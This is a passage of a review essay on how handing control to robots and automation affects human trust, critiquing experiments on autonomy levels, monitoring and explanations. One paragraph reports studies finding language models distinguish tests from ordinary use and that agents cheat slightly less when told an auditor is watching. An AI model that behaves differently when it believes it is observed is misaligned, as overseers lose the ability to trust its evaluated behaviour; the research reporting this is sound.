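Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that trust comes in degrees but the decision to delegate does not, because trust is either sufficient for delegating or insufficient. A scale with ten levels of autonomy seems to contradict this, as does their own work on delegation, in which a person can specify a task completely, minimally or anywhere in between. A supervisor could tell the robot to "take the north stairs and empty your tank at the valve", which leaves it little to decide, or only to "deal with the fire", which leaves it nearly everything.

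The claim that delegation is all or nothing holds if it refers to one task under one arrangement. At level 6, the supervisor either lets the wheeled robot leave or vetoes the move, with no option in between. Across arrangements, though, delegation clearly comes in degrees, and each level can require a different amount of trust.

In an invented example, a supervisor believes the assistant picks the right robot 70 per cent of the time, and expects to catch half of its mistakes when asked for approval. At level 5, the supervisor's confidence that the right robot will go is 70 + 15 = 85 per cent. At level 10, where nobody checks, it is 70 per cent. A supervisor who insists on 80 per cent will accept level 5 and refuse level 10, even though their strict trust is the same at both levels.

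The level a supervisor chooses is therefore a crude indicator of trust. If experience raises this supervisor's estimate of the assistant from 70 to 79 per cent, they will still refuse level 10, so an observer will see no change. If a second fire breaks out and they lower their requirement to 65 per cent, they will hand over full control without trusting the assistant any more than before.

### Control in place of trust

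A supervisor who doubts the assistant's judgement may check each proposal against the plan of the rig before approving it. This checking takes the place of strict trust, so a supervisor with more confidence in the assistant could check less and be equally sure of the outcome.

Control might also prevent strict trust from growing, because it offers another explanation for success. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) describes two older findings of this kind. In a 1958 study by Strickland, people playing supervisors monitored one worker more than another, and they trusted that worker less, although the two had done similar work. Malhotra and Murnighan found in 2002 that when there was a contract, people credited good behaviour to it rather than to the person who had signed it.

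The experiments by Schweitzer and colleagues had the opposite result. Pairs played repeated rounds in which one person could pass points to a partner, the points quadrupled, and the partner decided how many to return. The person passing points could see the partner's decision only in some rounds. When partners knew in advance which rounds these were, they cooperated in 88 per cent of the monitored rounds and 35 per cent of the rest. Yet the people passing points did so about as readily in both kinds of round. They mistook compliance under monitoring for trustworthiness, and passed more in unmonitored rounds after seeing more cooperation in monitored ones.

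When a supervisor has watched a machine succeed, they can often soundly infer that it will also succeed unwatched. A wheeled robot that doesn't respond to being watched will work the same way when the camera is off. The supervisor would be wrong only if they forgot how many of the successes depended on their own corrections.

### Control in addition to trust

Control can also make people willing to rely on something they would not trust on its own. A supervisor who would never send an unsupervised robot past a fuel store may send one with a working camera and a stop button. Strict trust, in the robot itself, hasn't changed, but broad trust, in the robot together with its controls, has increased. The increase comes from the checks, so it doesn't depend on the robot having motives.

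Supervisors then also have to judge how far to trust their own checks. In the example above, approval raised the supervisor's confidence from 70 to 85 per cent because they expected to catch half of the mistakes. If a second alarm distracts them and they catch only a tenth, their confidence should rise only to 73 per cent. A supervisor who stays at 85 has too much trust in their own checking, rather than in the assistant.

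### Whether control can improve a machine

In Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, control can raise strict trust by making the other party more willing or more effective. The 88 and 35 per cent figures above show how strongly monitoring can affect people's willingness.

Control can also make people less reliable. In *(De)motivational effects of feeling (dis)trusted*, Abraham and Krcal (2026) gave two workers unequal responsibility for a manager's earnings. The division did not affect the workers' own wages. Workers with the smaller share put in less effort when the manager had chosen it for them than when a random device had assigned it. Since the share was the same size in both cases, the difference came from how the workers interpreted the manager's choice. *The complex relationship between trusting and being trustworthy*, by Falcone and Miceli, identifies three "mental paths" by which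 being trusted can instead make somebody more trustworthy.

None of this can happen in a machine without motives, but control can still make such a machine more effective. Suppose the supervisor sees on camera that a door is blocked and corrects the robot's map. If the robot keeps the correction and finds its own way next time, the supervisor has good reason to increase their strict trust in it. If it needs the same help on every trip, only broad trust should rise. Control can also make the robot less effective, for instance if the robot must spend a third of its three minutes waiting for approval.

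A supervisor's trust depends less on whether a machine has motives than on whether the supervisor thinks it does. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* summarises a study of 373 people by Cantucci and colleagues in which delegation depended mainly on the robot's competence. But *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) reports that whether people delegated in simulated tasks depended on the intention they attributed to the robot as well as its capability. A supervisor who believes, even wrongly, that a robot is more careful under observation might therefore trust it less when nobody is watching.

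The belief is harder to dismiss if a language model runs the assistant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that all six models examined distinguish internally between tests and ordinary use. The evidence is mixed on whether observation changes what such models do. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), AI agents cheated slightly less after being told that a human auditor reviewed their chat, though the comparison was exploratory. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models acknowledged using a hint 21.8 per cent of the time when told that somebody was observing their reasoning. That was only 1.1 percentage points more than when they were not told, a difference that could easily be chance.

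### A forecast that people can adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily when they can adjust its output, even slightly. This suggests that control and trust do not simply oppose each other, since if they did, people with more control over a machine should use it less.

Their participants predicted real high-school students' percentile scores on a mathematics test and earned more for accurate predictions. A statistical model could make the predictions for them, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, participants in most conditions had to commit either to the model or to their own judgement. The researchers randomly varied how far those who chose the model could change its predictions.

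| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| *Study 1 (288 people in a laboratory, including a group given no choice)* | |
| Change nothing | 32% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| *Study 2 (816 people online)* | |
| Change nothing | 47% |
| Adjust by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Adjust by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
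| Adjust by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

This can fit the theory as a gain in broad trust, because people who didn't trust the model enough to accept it as it was did accept it once they could correct it. But the gain in accuracy seems much too small to explain the result. Someone allowed to adjust the model's forecasts by 2 percentiles could cut the average error from 17.5 to 15.5 at best, which would earn the same bonus. Allowing that adjustment still raised uptake by 21 percentage points. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome rather than a large amount.

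People can become more willing to use a model without trusting it more. In these two studies, the option to adjust the model's forecasts made participants much more willing to use it. But when participants rated their confidence in the model and estimated its error after the forecasts, the researchers found no interesting differences between the conditions. The choice to use the model also depended on how good people thought their own forecasts were. In a further experiment, the option to adjust raised the share of people choosing an algorithm's forecasts from 46 to 69 per cent, and it also raised the share choosing another person's forecasts, from 21 to 41 per cent.

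Study 3 is more relevant to later trust. The researchers randomly assigned 818 people to make ten forecasts either with the model alone or with some freedom to adjust its forecasts. Everyone then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more. Among those who had been free to adjust the forecasts, 30 per cent now chose the model alone, compared with 12 per cent of those who had been forced to accept them. The first group also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves.

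This suggests that giving up all control lowers later trust, but Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge another explanation. People in the model-only group made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never learned how bad they were at it and may have overrated themselves rather than underrated the model. A supervisor who hands over a whole emergency is in a similar position, since they can see the robot's mistakes but not the ones they would have made themselves. In other respects, the forecasting task was very different from an emergency such as a fire, because participants stood to earn a bonus of a dollar or less and had no time pressure.

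### Three predictions for later trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone say that control can increase or decrease trust, depending on the circumstances. That is probably true, but no single result could refute it. To derive predictions from the theory, one has to specify which belief the handover changes. As a starting point, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004) argue in *Trust Dynamics* that the effect of success on trust depends on what people attribute the success to, and they reject the idea that success always raises trust.

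Handing over control raises trust because the supervisor sees the robot cope without help and credits the robot. Suppose a good robot succeeds in 90 per cent of tasks and a poor one in 50 per cent, and the supervisor initially thinks either equally likely. After three unaided successes, the supervisor should be 85 per cent sure that the robot is good. If the supervisor can correct half of the robot's failures, good and poor robots succeed 95 and 75 per cent of the time, and three successes should leave the supervisor only 67 per cent sure.

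This advantage disappears if the supervisor remembers which successes needed a correction. A supervisor who examines each proposal at level 5 sees the robot's choices as well as one who watches it act at level 7, while a supervisor at level 1 sees no choices by the robot. Trust in the robot's judgement should therefore rise a good deal between level 1 and level 5, but not much after that. On the rig, the students with high control learned little about how well the assistant chooses, so the experiment made the comparison in which this effect should be largest.

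If this account is right, trust should rise after successful handovers and fall after failed ones, and supervisors should give the robot the credit when asked. Watching a recording of the robot choosing well should also raise trust about as much as a handover does.

**Handing over control lowers trust.** Supervisors may lose influence over the robot, understanding of its behaviour, or both. *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance* (2015) cites several studies in which people felt more confident with robots under human control. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) point out that a robot given a goal rather than a method may behave unexpectedly. For example, a supervisor who sees the wheeled robot turn away from the fire may not realise that it is going round a locked door.

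Losing influence over the robot and losing understanding of its actions would each lower a supervisor's trust after a handover, even if the robot did just as well as under close control. To tell the two apart, researchers could give some supervisors a veto that they never need to use, and others a running explanation but no veto. Lost influence was the problem if the veto restores trust, and lost understanding was the problem if the explanation does. Losing influence should also affect broad trust more than strict trust, because the robot's own abilities are the same with or without a veto.

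**Handing over control may make no difference to trust** if supervisors judge the robot by results, whoever made the decisions. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues found some support for this. When they varied how autonomous a Pepper robot appeared to be, ratings of its sincerity changed, but other dimensions of trust did not change significantly. Better evidence would come from an experiment where the difference in trust between levels of autonomy was close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, and the same questionnaire showed a clear difference in trust between the robot's successes and failures.

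An average effect close to zero could still result from two effects that cancel out. A supervisor may afterwards think the robot more capable but the whole operation less safe, and a single trust score would combine the two changes. Asking separately about the robot's ability and the likely outcome of the next fire would reveal both.

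## Experiments that assign the level of autonomy

If researchers assign levels of autonomy at random, a supervisor's existing trust cannot influence how much control they hand over. Any difference in trust afterwards must come from the level, from something that changed along with it, or from chance. The oil-rig experiment assigned levels this way, as did several others with stronger contrasts or fuller reporting. In the experiment with the clearest result, people trusted the robot much more when it had more autonomy, but it also did the job far more accurately in that condition. Experiments that kept the machine's behaviour about the same found little difference in trust, though some were too small to rule one out.

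Randomly assigning the level of autonomy guards against confounders, which influence both how much control is handed over and how much the supervisor later trusts the robot. It does not separate the effect of handing over control from the effect of the robot's performance, because performance usually depends on the level of autonomy. Suppose a robot steers better than its supervisor, so that giving it more autonomy improves the steering, and the supervisor then trusts it more. The extra autonomy caused the extra trust, but the supervisor might have trusted the robot just as much after seeing the same steering without giving up any control. This distinction matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what handing over control does in itself, though it may not matter to somebody choosing between two versions of a product.

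### When accuracy rises with autonomy

In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) had 24 people in Melbourne steer a robot arm in the next room. Participants moved a handle and watched the arm on a screen, trying to keep its tip on a target that followed a wavy path for ten seconds. They also tapped a rhythm on a keyboard so the researchers could gauge how much attention they had to spare while steering.

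The arm's position was always a mixture of what the person asked for and what the robot's own controller asked for:

**u** = γ**u**<sub>r</sub> + (1 − γ)**u**<sub>h</sub>

Here **u**<sub>r</sub> is the controller's position, **u**<sub>h</sub> is the person's, and γ is the level of autonomy, from 0 (the person steers alone) to 1 (the robot does). Suppose the target is at a height of 10 cm and the person's hand input is 15 cm. With γ at 0.2, the arm goes to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 15 = 14 cm, 4 cm too high. With γ at 0.8, it goes to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11 cm, 1 cm too high.

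The controller had the correct path, so raising γ was bound to make the arm more accurate unless people steered much worse. The average tracking error fell from 2.16 cm at γ = 0.2 to 0.83 cm at γ = 0.8. If people had steered equally well at both levels and the arm had followed its commands perfectly, the error would have fallen by three quarters, to about 0.54 cm. Perhaps people took less care when the robot had most of the control, which would be a form of reliance. The arm may also have lagged slightly behind its commands.

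After each round of five trials, participants rated their trust on the eight MDMT items for reliability and capability and on a single ten-point question. Both ratings were higher at the higher level of autonomy. F(1,22) was 41.4 for the MDMT items, and F was 129 for tracking error; chance alone would typically produce a value around 1. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have been more comfortable with a robot that performed better.

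The paper's published figures allow a rough check of this explanation. If autonomy affected trust only by improving accuracy, the correlation between level of autonomy and trust should equal the correlation between level and accuracy multiplied by the correlation between accuracy and trust. The paper gives the correlation between accuracy and trust as 0.56, ignoring its sign. The reported effect sizes imply a correlation of about 0.86 between level and accuracy, so the product is 0.48. They also imply a correlation of 0.48 to 0.50 between level and trust, so accuracy could account for the whole effect of autonomy on trust.

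This suggests, but doesn't prove, that autonomy had no effect of its own. The level of autonomy and accuracy were so closely correlated that the margin of error on any remaining effect of autonomy is about as large as the total effect. The calculation also treats two ratings from the same person as unrelated. Testing a less accurate robot would separate the effects of autonomy and accuracy better than a more sophisticated analysis would. If the controller's errors were as large as the person's and independent of them, settings of 0.2 and 0.8 would give equally accurate tracking, since each gives one party four-fifths of the weight. Pan and colleagues recommend testing imperfect robots but don't specify this design.

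Half the participants started with the low level of autonomy and half with the high level, and a preliminary analysis found no order effects on any measure. This seems to be only weak evidence against the suggestion from the oil rig that an initial handover leaves people more trusting. With 12 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.2 standard deviations. Everyone had also practised steering with no assistance and with a medium amount before the main trials, so nobody's first experience of the robot was a near-complete handover.

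### Holding the machine's reliability constant

Researchers can instead hold the machine's reliability constant and vary only how much it is allowed to do. In *Investigating Automation Level and Automation Reliability in Hybrid Automation Systems* (2025), 45 people performed a tracking task while they monitored gauges, answered calls and managed pumps. Each person worked at five levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automated. The researchers randomly assigned each person to automation that was 50, 70 or 99 per cent reliable.

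Performance rose with both the machine's level of autonomy and its reliability. The effect of level did not appear to depend on reliability, though groups of about 15 could easily miss such a pattern. The result shows that a machine that does more of a task can improve the joint performance of person and machine, even if each of its actions is no more reliable. When asked which level they would have preferred, participants tended to want a lower one if the automation kept failing. That is a judgement about reliance, and the study did not measure trust.

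In Rebensky and colleagues' experiment with four drones, the drones missed two targets in each five-minute mission. They also mislabelled two others at every level of autonomy that had them label targets. They were therefore about 92 per cent reliable at both detecting and labelling. Together, people and drones correctly identified 84 per cent of targets in the manual condition and 89 per cent in the consent condition, a small improvement compared with the fall in tracking error in Pan's experiment.

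Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each mission, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the four levels of autonomy (F(3,120) = 1.34, p = 0.26). The level accounted for 3.3 per cent of the relevant variation in trust. With this many people and levels, chance alone would produce 2.4 per cent on average, so the ratings show hardly any sign of an effect.

Workload and stress were significantly lower at the two higher levels of autonomy, but people did not trust the drones noticeably more. This makes it less likely that trust in the robot arm rose because the work was easier. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

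Two features of the drone experiment may have kept trust similar across the four conditions. The drones flew themselves and looked for targets in every condition, including the "manual" one. The researchers also told participants beforehand that the drones would be right about 90 per cent of the time. In the manual condition the drones labelled nothing, so participants could not come to trust the labelling by seeing the drones make good choices, but they already had a figure for how good it was.

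The results were less clear for the number of pictures that participants took themselves, which the study used as a behavioural sign of distrust. Participants took the most pictures in the advice condition. The researchers report a significant effect of autonomy level on the number of pictures (p = 0.039), but the test that combined pictures with ratings fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The reported F value for pictures, 2.68, corresponds to a p of 0.05 rather than 0.039, so either the F value or the p value is probably a misprint.

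The number of pictures taken is a doubtful sign of distrust here. The researchers point out that people in the manual condition were busy labelling targets and had less time to take pictures.

### Six people who did not count

The drone experiment's finding on trust also depends on who was excluded from the analysis. Of the 49 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded two for limited English and six as outliers, whose average trust ratings and picture counts were at least two standard deviations from the mean. Excluding people for limited English is fairly harmless, since the level of autonomy could not have affected their English. But the six outliers were excluded partly because of their trust ratings, which the experiment was designed to measure.

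Six is 13 per cent of the remaining 47. Even if the scores followed a bell curve, removing everyone more than two standard deviations from the mean would exclude about two people on each measure, none of them unusual. A participant who keeps taking pictures because they don't believe the drones may be the best example of distrust in the sample.

The exclusions could have pushed the result in either direction. A participant who lost trust in the drones at the first handover and rated them near the bottom for the rest of the session would have a very low average. The rule would remove that participant, and with them some evidence that a handover can lower trust. The rule would also remove someone who gave the drones full marks every time, which might make an effect of autonomy level easier to see, because that person's ratings had no room to rise. Excluding participants with extreme averages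 also reduces the spread of the scores, which can make a test look more precise than it is.

The researchers could have addressed this by reporting the result with and without the six participants. As it stands, the finding applies to people whose overall trust was moderate. A change in the level of autonomy may well matter most for supervisors with extreme views.

### Changing only what people believe

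In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues came closest to holding the robot's performance constant. They told 16 people that a humanoid Pepper robot was acting on its own and 17 others that a person was controlling it, but a hidden operator ran the robot in both groups. Pepper asked each person to show identification, help feed an absent friend's cat, play Sudoku and dance.

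People who believed the robot was autonomous gave it higher average ratings on all four parts of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), which ran up to about 7.

| Part of the scale | Told "autonomous" | Told "remotely controlled" | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 6.36 | 5.16 | 0.04 |
| Capable | 5.85 | 5.10 | 0.14 |
| Reliable | 5.62 | 5.13 | 0.35 |
| Ethical | 6.01 | 5.88 | 0.94 |

Only the difference in sincerity was significant, and it would not remain significant after a correction for testing four parts, which would lower the threshold to 0.0125. The two groups also differed in more than belief, because an experimenter tried to make the story convincing by "checking" the supposedly remote-controlled robot before each task and announcing that it was ready. A robot that needs checking before every task may seem less capable, whoever controls it.

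Participants in this experiment did not hand over control either. Pepper gave them instructions, and appeared either to act autonomously or to be controlled by a stranger in another room. The experiment tests whether people trust a robot more when it seems to act by itself, which is only part of what changes when a supervisor gives up control.

### When the software can change the level

The supervisor may also care who can start a handover. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou and colleagues had 20 people guide a simulated robot through a disaster site to a victim and back, five times. Operators could drive with a joypad or click on a destination and let the robot drive there itself. Ten operators had sole control over switching between these modes, while for the other ten the software also switched modes when the robot's progress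 fell too far short of a route planner's estimate.

Each run included 30 seconds of interference with the robot's laser sensor, which made its own navigation worse, and 30 seconds of a distracting puzzle, which made the operator's driving worse. Both groups therefore had good reasons to switch in both directions. The robot navigated on its own for 80 per cent of the time when only the operator could switch and 77 per cent when the software could too. Because the amount of autonomy was almost the same, the groups differed mainly in who could change the level.

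Average trust was 4.39 out of 5 when only the operator could switch and 4.71 when the software could too. The difference was not significant, but each group had only ten people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.2 to +0.8 points. If the true difference were as large as the observed one, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in four, and detecting it reliably would require about 40 people per group.

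Chiou and colleagues put more weight on the change over time. Trust rose significantly between the first and fifth runs when the software could switch, but not when only the operator could. The increases were nearly the same, however, at 0.3 points (from 4.6 to 4.9) and 0.2 points (from 4.35 to 4.55). To show that trust grew differently in the two groups, the researchers would have had to compare the increases directly rather than test each one separately for significance.

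One of the two trust questions was whether the robot's performance was an important contribution to the team's success. Software that can also decide when to switch contributes more almost by definition, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean the operator is more willing to depend on it.

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared human-initiated with robot-initiated switching in a simulated office. Robot-initiated switching made the work more efficient and less demanding, while human-initiated switching left operators more aware of the situation. The researchers also measured trust, but their main conclusions concern efficiency and awareness. Those results alone do not predict whether trust would rise or fall. An operator who is less aware of what a robot is doing might trust it more because they see fewer mistakes,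 or less because they can't follow it.

Software can also vary the level of autonomy according to how busy the supervisor is. Ewart de Visser and Raja Parasuraman (2011; abstract in ScienceGate's *adaptive aiding*) tested this with people supervising several air and ground vehicles on a reconnaissance mission. They had no help recognising targets, static help fixed in advance, or adaptive help that depended on the task load. Trust and self-confidence were higher, and workload lower, with adaptive help than in either other condition.

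Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, notes that the adaptive aid stepped in only at busy moments, and thinks this made it seem neither intrusive nor unhelpful. If so, people put more trust in the aid that did less, which conflicts with the idea that trust simply rises with the level of autonomy. But the adaptive aid may also have had fewer chances to make visible mistakes, especially since it worked when people were too busy to check it. Good timing and unnoticed errors would both raise trust, but only good timing would justify it.

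### What the meta-analyses can separate

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of 11 experiments, so it might detect an effect that each of them was too small to show. It found that a robot's performance had the largest effect on trust, 0.71 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 for attributes such as its appearance and personality. The estimate for performance came from only two studies.

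Neither figure is an estimate for the level of autonomy. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), the Army report on the same project, lists "level of automation" as one kind of performance, alongside reliability, failure rates and false alarms. It also reports finding no usable studies for several of the factors it lists. Even with more data, an average over the whole performance category would not separate the effect of how much a robot does from the effect of how well it does it.

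*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), by Kristin Schaefer and three co-authors, later extended the work to automation in general. Across the 30 studies used to compare conditions, the average effect on trust was 0.48 standard deviations for all factors together and 0.53 for those related to the automation. This is firmer evidence that the machine's characteristics matter, but the category is again much broader than autonomy.

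Johnson comes closer to the question by comparing adaptive automation with arrangements that never change. Across 35 studies, trust was about 0.40 standard deviations higher with adaptive automation. However, the comparison group combined manual control with static automation. Adaptive automation gives the machine more to do than manual control but often less than static automation, so a single average cannot show whether more autonomy raises trust. Task performance was also 0.35 standard deviations better with adaptive automation, which leaves the same ambiguity as in the robot-arm experiment.

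There are other reasons for caution about the 0.40. Johnson counts both questionnaire scores and appropriate reliance as trust, although people can rely on a machine they don't trust. Johnson gives numerical confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload, but for trust reports only that the interval was wider. Johnson also doesn't identify the 35 studies, so nobody can easily redo the analysis with manual and static controls kept apart.

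None of the three projects therefore shows whether the level of autonomy affects trust separately from performance, because their categories were too broad.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments that assigned a level and measured trust differ in almost every respect that could matter. The table compares four of them.

| Study | Task | Levels | People | Design | Trust measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
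| Pan and colleagues | Steer a robot arm along a path | Robot has 20% or 80% of the weight | 24 | Everyone met both levels | Eight MDMT items and a single question | Trust much higher at 80%, and so was accuracy |
| Rebensky and colleagues | Identify targets with four drones | Manual, advice, consent, veto | 41 analysed | Everyone met all four levels | Ten-point ratings and pictures taken manually | No significant difference in ratings |
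| Chiou and colleagues | Guide a robot to a victim and back | Only the operator can switch, or the software can too | 20 | Two separate groups | Two five-point questions | 4.39 against 4.71, not significant |
| Fallahi and colleagues | Follow a robot's requests in a house | Robot described as remote-controlled or autonomous | 33 | Two separate groups | MDMT | Only sincerity differed significantly |

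Small samples explain some of the disagreement. With ten people per group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. With groups of 16 and 17, the minimum is about 1.0. The meta-analyses suggest that typical effects on trust are around half a standard deviation. An experiment would need about 100 people per group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, Johnson's figure. The non-significant results on the disaster site and with the Pepper robot are therefore compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one.

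Sample size does not explain why the results of Pan and Rebensky differ. The drone experiment had more people, and each person experienced every level of autonomy. It therefore had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in trust between two levels of 0.45 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of people's individual changes in trust. The effect in the robot-arm experiment was about 1.3 standard deviations on the same scale. If changing the drones' level of autonomy had a nearly as strong effect on trust, the experiment would almost certainly have detected it.

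Performance is the most obvious explanation. The robot arm's error fell by 61 per cent between the two levels, while the drones were equally reliable throughout and the overall score rose by less than five percentage points. The MDMT items in the robot-arm experiment also specifically covered reliability and capability, so a more accurate robot ought to have scored higher on them. These differences between the experiments weren't randomly assigned, so they don't establish that performance was responsible. But performance fits both results without assuming that handing over control itself affects trust.

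Each experiment also used "level" to mean something different. In the robot-arm experiment, it was the robot's share of every movement, and participants could not approve or reject the robot's contribution. This arrangement has no obvious place on the ten-level scale. In the drone experiment, the level was a permission to label targets; on the disaster site, it was a permission to change who was driving; and in the Pepper experiment, it was a story. There is no reason to expect these to affect trust in the same way, or to expect an average across them to be meaningful.

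Any of these changes may also alter how responsible people feel. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, showed 33 people video simulations of a self-driving ground vehicle that either asked the operator whether to take over or made every decision itself. Operators felt significantly more responsible when the vehicle asked, without reporting a correspondingly higher workload. Supervisors who feel responsible may attribute more of the outcome, good or bad, to themselves and so learn less about the machine from it. The experiment measured confidence and perceived reliability rather than trust itself, so it is unclear whether responsibility accounts for any of the differences in the table.

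People may care more about the information that comes with a level of autonomy than about the level itself. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people used a joystick to direct a robot in shelving and sorting tasks, with several versions of the interface. In each task, 22 of them preferred a version in which the robot shared control and gave them visual or auditory feedback. For shelving, one of the other three preferred plain joystick control and two preferred shared control without feedback, and for sorting these numbers were reversed. These are preferences rather than trust ratings, but they suggest that an experiment that varies the level of autonomy can miss what people care about most if they can't tell what the robot is trying to do.

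## What the supervisor sees the robot do after the handover

Handing over control can also affect trust indirectly, because supervisors adjust their trust to what they see the robot do. A robot that makes more of its own decisions has more chances to succeed, fail or do something unexpected. The supervisor's trust will probably rise if the wheeled robot finds its own way to the east tower in forty seconds, and fall if it gets stuck on a staircase. In Pan and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, handing over control may have affected trust in this way, through better accuracy.

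### What one success or failure does to trust

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to rate their trust in an automated aid after each of 40 decisions. Participants first looked at 150 pictures. For each decision, they chose from memory which of two similar pictures they had seen, saw which one the aid recommended, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was correct. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group, but participants knew only that it was imperfect.

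The table shows how trust changed, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two other combinations were too rare to analyse.

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

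An error lowered trust about three times as much as a correct recommendation raised it. At that ratio, the aid had to be right about 75% of the time to keep trust steady.

After the last decision, trust averaged 57 for the aid that was 70 per cent reliable, 74 for the one at 80 per cent and 82 for the one at 90. Final trust was about 1.3 points higher for each extra percentage point of reliability. It was also 4.5 points higher for every ten extra points of general propensity to trust automation, which the researchers measured beforehand. Reliability had no significant effect on how far a single success or error moved trust. Yang and colleagues conclude that people ended up trusting the less reliable aid less because its errors added up.

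When the aid was wrong, trust fell by 3.7 points if people kept their own correct answer, but by 5.0 points if they switched to the aid's answer. A supervisor who rejects a bad proposal at level 5 is like the people who kept their answer, while a supervisor at level 7 sees the robot act on its mistake. Each error may therefore reduce trust more after a handover, even if the robot makes no more errors than before. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose whether to follow the advice, and they probably gave in when they were already unsure.

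Correct advice raised people's trust more when they had first chosen wrongly themselves. Supervisors who hand over a decision rarely learn how well they would have done, like the people in Dietvorst's experiment who made no forecasts of their own.

The aid only made recommendations, so these results show how people respond to a machine's record, not how they respond to giving it more control.

### An unexpected detour

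Kox and colleagues had 82 people follow a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission to test how people react when a robot pursues its goal in an unexpected way. The robot had to find the fastest safe route to a supply drop, while the participant stayed close and counted barrels that might contain explosives. In a training mission, the robot followed the planned route across a bridge, but in the main mission it left the route before the river was in sight.

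The researchers randomly varied whether the robot explained its turn and how the mission ended. The robot either said that the river had dried up and that it had found a faster route, or turned without saying anything. The participants then learned either that they had arrived two minutes early or that quicksand had blocked the crossing and the mission had failed.

Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness several times on a seven-point scale. Just after the detour, ratings were 1.2 points lower for the silent robot than for the one that explained itself. By the end, the gap had shrunk to 0.8 points. The outcome made a bigger difference, with final ratings 1.6 points higher after a success than after a failure.

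Kox and colleagues expected an explanation to soften the effect of failure, but found no sign of this (p = 0.445 for the interaction). With about 20 people in each of the four groups, they could have missed a moderate effect. If the effects of explanation and outcome add together, the silent robot that succeeded ended with a score about 0.8 points higher than the robot that explained itself and failed, though that difference was not significant.

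The explanation kept trust up even when the robot's reason for the detour was wrong. In the failed missions, the riverbed had not dried out completely. Until they learned this, participants who had heard the explanation trusted the robot about as much as those whose detour would succeed. The researchers see explanations as a way to calibrate trust, and they can be if the robot's reasons are good. But a supervisor who hears a plausible reason may feel less need to check it.

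One version of the robot gave an explanation and the other never spoke, so the voice itself could have affected trust. But regular spoken updates made no difference to trust during the training mission, when everything went to plan, which suggests that the content of the explanation mattered more than the voice.

The robot had the same authority in all four groups, so the experiment shows how a surprise after a handover affects trust, not how the handover itself does. The participants were also teammates who had to follow the robot, whereas a supervisor on the rig could have stopped it and sent it back to the bridge. Having that control might make the same detour less alarming.

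### A robot that is busy

More autonomy also allows a robot to refuse. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through the game, the robot did not come when the player needed it but arrived 30 seconds later, because it was helping somebody leave the building. Half of the players saw only the message "I'm busy", while the other half read that the robot first had to help someone evacuate.

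A question about trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, appeared nine times during the game.

| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Had to help someone evacuate | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust. But trust then recovered almost completely among players who had received the explanation, and only about halfway among the others. The final difference was significant (p = 0.026), and the game was the same for both groups after the refusal.

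In the military mission, by contrast, an explanation prevented the initial drop in trust. This may be because the detour did participants no immediate harm, whereas the firefighting players faced a fire without help. Webb and colleagues suggest that people respond emotionally to being turned down and judge the reason later.

The longer questionnaire gives much weaker evidence that explaining helps. Players completed a version of Schaefer's trust scale before and after the game, and the average fell by 6.4 points out of 100 with "I'm busy" and by 5.8 with the explanation. The researchers emphasise that only the 6.4-point fall was significant (p = 0.047, against 0.090), but the two falls are almost the same size. Either the questionnaire missed an effect that the quick ratings picked up, or the explanation helped less than those ratings suggest. "I'm busy" is also a rather rude message to compare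 with a good reason, and a polite refusal without a reason might have done better.

If the robot had passed the decision to the player, as Webb and Hunt recommend for choices like this, the player would have known about the civilian from the start instead of discovering that the robot had other priorities.

### Whether errors cost more trust at higher levels

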